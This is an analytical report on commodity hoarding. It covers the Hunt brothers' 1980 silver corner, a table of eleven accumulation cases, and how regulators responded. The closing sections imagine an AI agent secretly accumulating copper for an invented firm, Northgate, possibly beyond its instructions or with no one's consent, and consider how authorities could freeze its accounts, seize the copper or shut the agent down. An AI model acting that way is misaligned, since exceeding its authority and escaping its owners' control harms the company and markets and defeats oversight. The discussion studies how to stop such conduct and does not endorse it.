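The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities brokers, investigated the case because it nearly ruined several of them. Its staff report, *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), traces the buying to the early 1970s. Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, sons of a Texas oil billionaire, decided that silver was too cheap at about $2 an ounce. Bunker bought some 20 million ounces in late 1973, and the brothers eventually accumulated about 50 million. In 1976 they took delivery of more through companies they controlled. For the next three years they mostly maintained their futures positions by replacing each contract with a later one.

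The buying sped up in the summer of 1979. The Hunts and two Saudi investors set up a Bermuda company, International Metals Investment Co. (IMIC), which bought futures on about 50 million ounces of silver in August and September. Bunker, Herbert and IMIC together controlled 123 million ounces at the end of July and 195 million, or about 6,100 tonnes, by 1 January 1980. About half of that was in futures, and the total was one and a half times as much as Berkshire Hathaway bought in 1997. Silver rose from around $9 an ounce to $34.45 at the end of December, and passed $50 on 17 January.

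The SEC counted 21 Hunt relatives and related companies that held or traded silver, through about 20 futures brokers. The brokers knew the family was enormously rich, but not how much silver it had bought elsewhere or how much it owed.

### What officials knew, and why they waited

The CFTC already had reason to watch the Hunt family's accounts together. In April 1977, according to the agency, it had asked a court to make seven Hunts and a related company sell the soybean futures they held above the legal limit.

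Neither the agency nor the exchanges had set such a limit for silver when the Hunts' buying accelerated. *Speculative Position Limits and Metals* (Berkovitz, 2010) recounts that Congress urged the new agency in 1974 to regulate silver futures effectively. But in 1976 an advisory committee recommended replacing position limits with better surveillance. The agency's own economists disagreed the next year and recommended limits wherever large speculative positions could unduly influence a market.

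In October 1979, CFTC staff warned that the Hunts might own "perhaps as much as half" of the silver trading on the main exchanges, according to ThinkAdvisor's *The Silver Crisis* (2009). The commissioners could not agree on a response and took no action. The Chicago Board of Trade adopted an emergency limit of 600 contracts that month, but Comex, the New York exchange, waited until January.

Walter Goldschmidt, the chairman of the broker ContiCommodity, thought both had been too slow. He told a U.S. Senate hearing that June (*Price Volatility in the Silver Futures Market*, 1980) that limits should have come in September, when the clearing houses could see how large some positions were. He said most people in the business had thought the silver market too big and too international to need limits, and that imposing a limit on existing positions amounts to a forced sale. Goldschmidt was not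 neutral, since his firm's customers were the other large buyers of silver.

By the end of December, the Hunts and these customers together owned more than half of the deliverable silver in Comex's approved depositories. They also held March contracts for 122% of the total stock, roughly two and a half times what everyone else combined could deliver. This was the situation described in the CFTC's main surveillance question, except that two groups held the position between them.

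Other agencies knew much less. Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that during the autumn and winter his staff had only press rumours about the size of the Hunts' position (Volcker (1980)). The House committee later concluded that the agencies had not coordinated or cooperated adequately. But the CFTC's staff had the essential fact by October, and the commissioners disagreed about whether it justified intervening.

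### The exchange changes the rules

On 7 January 1980, Comex limited each trader to 500 contracts in the nearest months and 2,000 overall. It explained that several large buyers "apparently seek to use the futures market as a vehicle to acquire silver bullion". That complaint would fit a hoarder well, because it is about acquiring the metal, whether or not the buyer plans to sell it at a profit.

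Harsher rules followed two weeks later. On 21 January, Comex allowed trading only to liquidate existing positions. The Chicago exchange did the same the next day for its three nearest contracts, and ordered traders to cut their February positions by a quarter in each of the next four weeks. On 23 January, Comex told brokers to treat the accounts of four Hunts and IMIC as a single account. Starting 4 February, it also doubled the margin at certain firms from $30,000 to $60,000 a contract for positions as large as the Hunts'.

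Silver fell by about $10 on 22 January, to $34. Small traders had already left the market, and the new rules had removed most potential buyers, according to Portland State University's *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*. High prices had also reduced industrial demand and brought in new supplies.

The Hunts and others complained that some Comex governors, or their employers, had sold silver short and stood to gain from the rules. In 1982, a CFTC review reported finding no evidence to prove a conflict of interest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80*, Comex had imposed the limits under pressure from the CFTC.

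The liquidation order reduced the family's ability to buy new futures, but the new rules did not stop the family from acquiring silver. It took delivery on its contracts as they matured instead of selling them. In mid-January it had also agreed to buy 28.5 million ounces from the trading firm Phibro for $1.04 billion.

### How debt ended it

While silver was rising, the Hunts had been receiving cash from the futures market. Their position covered 96.8 million ounces at the start of January, so each $1 rise in the price per ounce brought them $96.8 million in variation margin. By the end of 1979 they had received about $1.4 billion this way and withdrawn most of it from their accounts. Raising the deposit on each contract did little to stop them while they had that much cash coming in.

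When the price fell, the family had to make the payments instead of receiving them. It also had to pay for the silver it was taking delivery of, including $434 million due to Phibro on 31 March. Its silver loans rose from $522 million on 17 January to $1.42 billion on 27 March.

Lenders then began to refuse the Hunts' requests for loans. Barclays turned down a request for $100 million, partly because it feared that selling so much silver after a default would depress the price and leave the loan uncovered. Several banks cited the Federal Reserve's programme to restrain speculative lending. The Federal Reserve later said that loans to maintain the Hunts' existing position had not broken its guidelines, but the banks' caution had already deprived the family of cash.

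The price stayed between $31 and $38.50 for about six weeks after the January rules. On 10 March it began to fall again, and by 27 March it was $10.80. IMIC missed a $45 million margin call on 13 March. Four days later the Hunts told their broker Bache that they could not pay another $44 million in cash. By 26 March they had stopped paying their brokers, and by the close on 28 March five of the six securities brokers had sold nearly all of the family's futures.

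Bache asked the CFTC to close the silver market, and the agency refused. Time's *He Has a Passion for Silver* reports that the agency's chairman, James Stone, said its main job in silver was to protect small customers, and that the Hunt family owned 5.6% of Bache's parent company. On 28 March the commissioners voted not to suspend trading, according to the CFTC. Comex had already given the brokers some relief by cutting margin requirements by a third, which freed about $80 million for Bache.

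Borrowing made the fall in silver's price harder to withstand. If two owners each had a claim to 96.8 million ounces when silver fell from $34 to $10.80 an ounce, the one with futures would have to find about $2.25 billion in cash. The one who had paid for metal in a vault would be poorer on paper but would owe nothing and still have all the silver.

The exchange rules helped end the price rise that had been funding the Hunts' purchases. But the rules had been in force for two months when the Hunts defaulted, and the CFTC's staff had known about the position for five months. Even then, the family did not lose all its silver. Its oil company, Placid, borrowed $1.1 billion from 13 banks to repay the brothers' debts. In return, the brothers and IMIC put their remaining silver into a partnership managed by a Placid subsidiary. The partnership valued the silver at $1.29 billion, or $14.05 an ounce,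 which implies about 92 million ounces.

Legal action came much later. The CFTC accused the brothers of manipulation on 28 February 1985. On 20 August 1988, a New York jury found that they and their brother Lamar had conspired to corner the market, and awarded more than $130 million to Minpeco, a Peruvian state-owned company. Bunker and Herbert filed for bankruptcy to avoid posting a $225 million bond for their appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Hunt Brothers Seek Bankruptcy Court Protection*.

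In October 1981, the CFTC required exchanges to set position limits in every futures contract. In 1992, it relaxed the rule by letting exchanges use accountability levels instead of fixed limits for certain metals outside the delivery month. Comex treats copper this way today.

### Eleven cases compared

The table puts the Hunts beside the ten earlier cases. "Too late" means that the holder had already lost or given up its position.

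| Case | Buying began | First warning to an authority | First compulsory measure | End of the holder's control | Start to warning | Warning to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet wheat | 5 July 1972 | July 1972 (inferred) | None against the buyer | No forced end; shipments until July 1973 | Under 4 weeks | No measure |
| Hunts' silver | Late 1973; faster from August 1979 | By October 1979 | October 1979 in Chicago; 7 January 1980 at Comex | Late March 1980 for most futures; by end of May 1980 for the brothers' direct control of the metal | About 6 years, or 2 months from the faster buying | Under a month in Chicago; about 3 months at Comex |
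| Ferruzzi's soybeans | By spring 1989 | By May 1989 | Early July 1989 | By 20 July 1989 (futures only) | Unknown | About 2 months |
| Sumitomo's copper | Late 1993 | 1991 | CFTC order, May 1998 | From May 1996 | Warning came about 2 years before | About 7 years; too late |
| Berkshire's silver | 25 July 1997 | By 30 January 1998 | None | By spring 2006, by choice | About 6 months | No measure |
| Kraft's wheat | Early December 2011 | Early December 2011 (inferred) | Complaint, 1 April 2015 | Mid-December 2011 | Days | 3 years 4 months; too late |
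| Nickel shorts | Many months before March 2022 (selling) | By 14 February 2022 | 7 March 2022 | After 8 March 2022 | Many months | 3 weeks |
| Megaspeed's chips (denies wrongdoing) | 2023 | By 2024 | None known | Unresolved | Up to 2 years | No known measure |
| EarthMade's servers (alleged) | 2023 | By 29 September 2026 | Arrest, 1 October 2026 | When the servers were shipped on | Up to 3 years 9 months | 2 days from indictment; too late |
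| Super Micro servers (alleged) | Around October 2023 | Date unknown | Commerce's hold, date unknown; charges in March 2026 | When the servers were shipped on | Unknown | Unknown; 2 years 5 months from start to charges |
| Mercuria's aluminium | First half of 2025 | By May 2025 (inferred) | Early June 2025 | Second half of September 2025 (dominance only) | Under 5 months | About a month |

An authority clearly forced the holder to lend or reduce a position in only three of these cases: the Hunts, Ferruzzi and Mercuria. All three had large positions on exchanges, and the first measure came within about three months of the warning. The nickel measures gave the sellers more time but did not make them reduce their positions. The chip cases are less comparable because the buyers allegedly passed the servers on instead of keeping them.

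The three holders also kept their goods when the measures took effect. Ferruzzi still had its soybeans and Mercuria its aluminium. The Hunts lost direct control of their silver because they needed to repay their lenders.

### What made the difference

The delay in stopping an accumulation was most reliably shorter when the position was concentrated on one exchange. The LME could compare Mercuria's contracts with the stock in its warehouses every morning, and it acted without waiting for a price spike. Price spikes shortened the delay in other cases. Comex had no silver limit until the price had more than tripled in five months, and when the nickel price rose by more than two-thirds in one day, the LME intervened that evening.

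Informers made less difference than one might expect. The 1991 letter about Sumitomo's copper trades had no effect, but the offshore bank's vouchers soon led to a confession because Sumitomo could check them against its own books.

Delays were longest when the buyer had a plausible use for the goods, as Sumitomo and Kraft did, or when the evidence was scattered among several sellers and offices, as with the Soviet wheat. In the silver case, officials had the information but had no limit to enforce and did not agree on what to do.

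Prosecution took even longer. The CFTC did not file a complaint against Global Minerals and Metals, the merchant that had worked with Sumitomo's trader, until May 1999, for conduct in the last three months of 1995 (CFTC). A penalty three or five years later may discourage other companies, but a buyer could easily finish two years of hoarding before then.

All these figures come from accumulations that somebody found, which were probably easier to find than the rest. Suppose authorities found two of ten hoards after six months and never found the other eight. A table of known cases would omit those eight and show an average delay of six months. Big price movements, defaults and prosecutions also attract investigators and journalists, so cases without them are less likely to leave a record. Berkshire's silver is in the table partly because the company announced it.

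The table therefore can't be used to estimate the odds of catching a patient hoarder, but it shows that some very large positions lasted for months or years after an authority heard about them.

### A holder who owes nothing

Northgate Storage, the invented copper buyer, would be in a much stronger position than the Hunts. Suppose it has bought its 25,000 tonnes from merchants for $250 million, paid in full, and stored the copper in its own warehouse. It has no futures or loans, and it does not want to sell.

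A phone call might still work if the AI agent had exceeded its instructions, because the company's managers might not know how much it had bought. If they had ordered the purchases themselves, they could explain the plan and carry on. Forced lending would not apply to copper in a private warehouse. Lower limits, higher margins and a liquidation order would affect only futures, and Northgate had none.

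A falling price would not force it to sell either. If copper dropped from $10,000 a tonne to $5,000, the hoard would lose $125 million in value, but no broker could demand that money. Northgate would still have to pay rent, insurance and security costs. Any spare cash it had would buy twice as much copper as before.

An emergency order would probably not help. The CFTC's power concerns orderly trading in futures contracts, and a quiet purchase of 0.1% of the world's annual copper output is hard to describe as a major market disturbance. Even if the agency closed the copper futures market, Northgate would still have the copper in its warehouse.

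That leaves measures aimed at the buyer's money, its goods or the AI system itself.

Freezing the AI system's bank accounts would stop most new purchases, but an authority needs legal grounds to do it. The *Futures Trading Act of 1982* allows the CFTC to ask a court, without first warning the other side, to stop someone from moving assets or destroying records. This power is for enforcing commodities law, so it would be of little use against a buyer who had not broken that law. The legal grounds would be much stronger if the system had used stolen money. The money's owner could ask the bank to block further payments, and a court might order the return of whatever the money had bought.

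Seizure is the only one of these measures that deals with the stock directly. In April 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered Americans to hand over most of their gold coins and bullion to the Federal Reserve in exchange for other money at the official price. The government wanted to end the hoarding of gold, and the order applied to owners who had not manipulated anything, whether or not they owed a debt.

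### A law against accumulation itself

The United States still has a narrower law of this kind. The Defense Production Act of 1950 makes it a crime to hoard materials that the President has designated as scarce or threatened (OFW Law, *Defense Production Act Update*, 2020).

The US government used the Defense Production Act's anti-hoarding provisions early in the COVID-19 pandemic. President Trump signed the order on 23 March 2020 (Federal Register, *Preventing Hoarding of Health and Medical Resources*, 2020), and the health department issued its list of designated materials two days later. The list had 15 categories (Mondaq, 2020), including N-95 masks, other respirators and portable ventilators (Inside Government Contracts, *Defense Production Act Anti-Hoarding Provisions Invoked for Coronavirus*, 2020).

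On 30 March, federal agents found one trader holding about 192,000 N-95 masks. The health department ordered the trader to supply them to the government, promised to pay the pre-pandemic price, and sent the masks to health workers in New York and New Jersey. This took about a week from the designation. No authority in the table's 11 cases took goods so quickly.

The same law would be easier to use against Northgate than the law on manipulation, because prosecutors would only need to show that the company had accumulated more copper than its business reasonably required, and Northgate uses none. A company with real factories would have a better defence. Microsoft, for instance, could say that the chips it could not plug in were for unfinished data centres.

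But the President would first have to designate copper, and a stock of 25,000 tonnes is too small to threaten the national supply. The masks were desperately scarce and hospitals were asking for them, whereas a hoarder who bought slowly might cause no visible shortage until much later. The law also doesn't require people to report routinely what they own, so someone would have to find the copper before the ban could help.

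Governments may hesitate to use such powers even in an emergency. According to Mondaq, the Trump administration was reluctant to compel companies under the Act in the spring of 2020 and preferred to negotiate with them. If the government ordered Northgate to sell it the copper and paid a market rate of $10,000 a tonne, Northgate would get back $250 million and could try to buy again, unless the ban remained in force.

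### Stopping the AI agent

Shutting down or restricting the AI agent would address the source of the buying. How hard that would be depends on who wanted the copper. If the agent had exceeded its instructions, the owner could withdraw its access to the company's accounts the same day. If the owner had ordered the hoard, an authority would have to persuade or compel the owner to stop, because the owner could replace the agent with another program or a human buyer.

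An agent acting without anyone's consent would have no owner to give that order. The company whose computers it was running on could switch it off if somebody had traced the purchases to the agent. Banks and brokers could also close the accounts it was using, even if they did not know where it was running.

None of this would remove the copper from the warehouse. Contracts the agent had already made in Northgate's name might also remain binding. If Northgate owned 10,000 tonnes and had another 5,000 on order when somebody stopped the agent, the hoard could still grow by half. Investigators would need the agent's records to find those orders, so they would have good reason to copy them before shutting the agent down.
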